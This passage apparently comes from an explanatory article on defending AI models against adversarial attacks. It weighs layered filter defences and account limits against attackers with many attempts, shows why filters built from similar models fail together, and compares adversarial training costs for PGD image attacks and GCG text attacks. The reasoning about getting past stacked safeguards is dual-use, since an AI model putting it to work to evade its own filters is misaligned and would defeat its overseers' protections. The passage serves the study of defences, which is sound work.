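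Others say that a defence need not be unbreakable if breaking it costs enough. Robey compares the usual plan to a stack of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers the holes in the one before. If three layers each independently let through 10 per cent of attacks, one attack in 1,000 succeeds. An attacker with unlimited attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 700 tries. If the company closes each account after ten attempts, the attacker needs about 70 accounts for the same chance, which is a real expense for most people.

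The calculation fails if all the filters miss the same unusual answer, as they may if they are built from similar models. Three layers are then hardly better than one. If the components are public, an attacker can practise on copies without using up attempts on the real system. Someone with a lot to gain may also be willing to pay for 70 accounts. The argument is therefore much stronger for casual misuse than for attacks on an agent that controls something valuable.

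Images give defenders one advantage that text does not, because the gradient that lets attackers compute an image attack with little computation also lets defenders produce training examples with little computation. Schlarmann's team used ten PGD steps for each training image, and Malik and colleagues found that three were enough and that five did slightly worse. Training a language model on fresh text attacks at every update would take far more computation, because each step of GCG takes much more than a PGD step.

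Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific progress study problems narrow enough to state formally. Attacks that force an exact message also come close to meeting this standard, because the budget is a number and a program can check whether the message appears. This allowed Malik's team to establish that a defence with no failures at 4/255 failed most of the time at 8/255.
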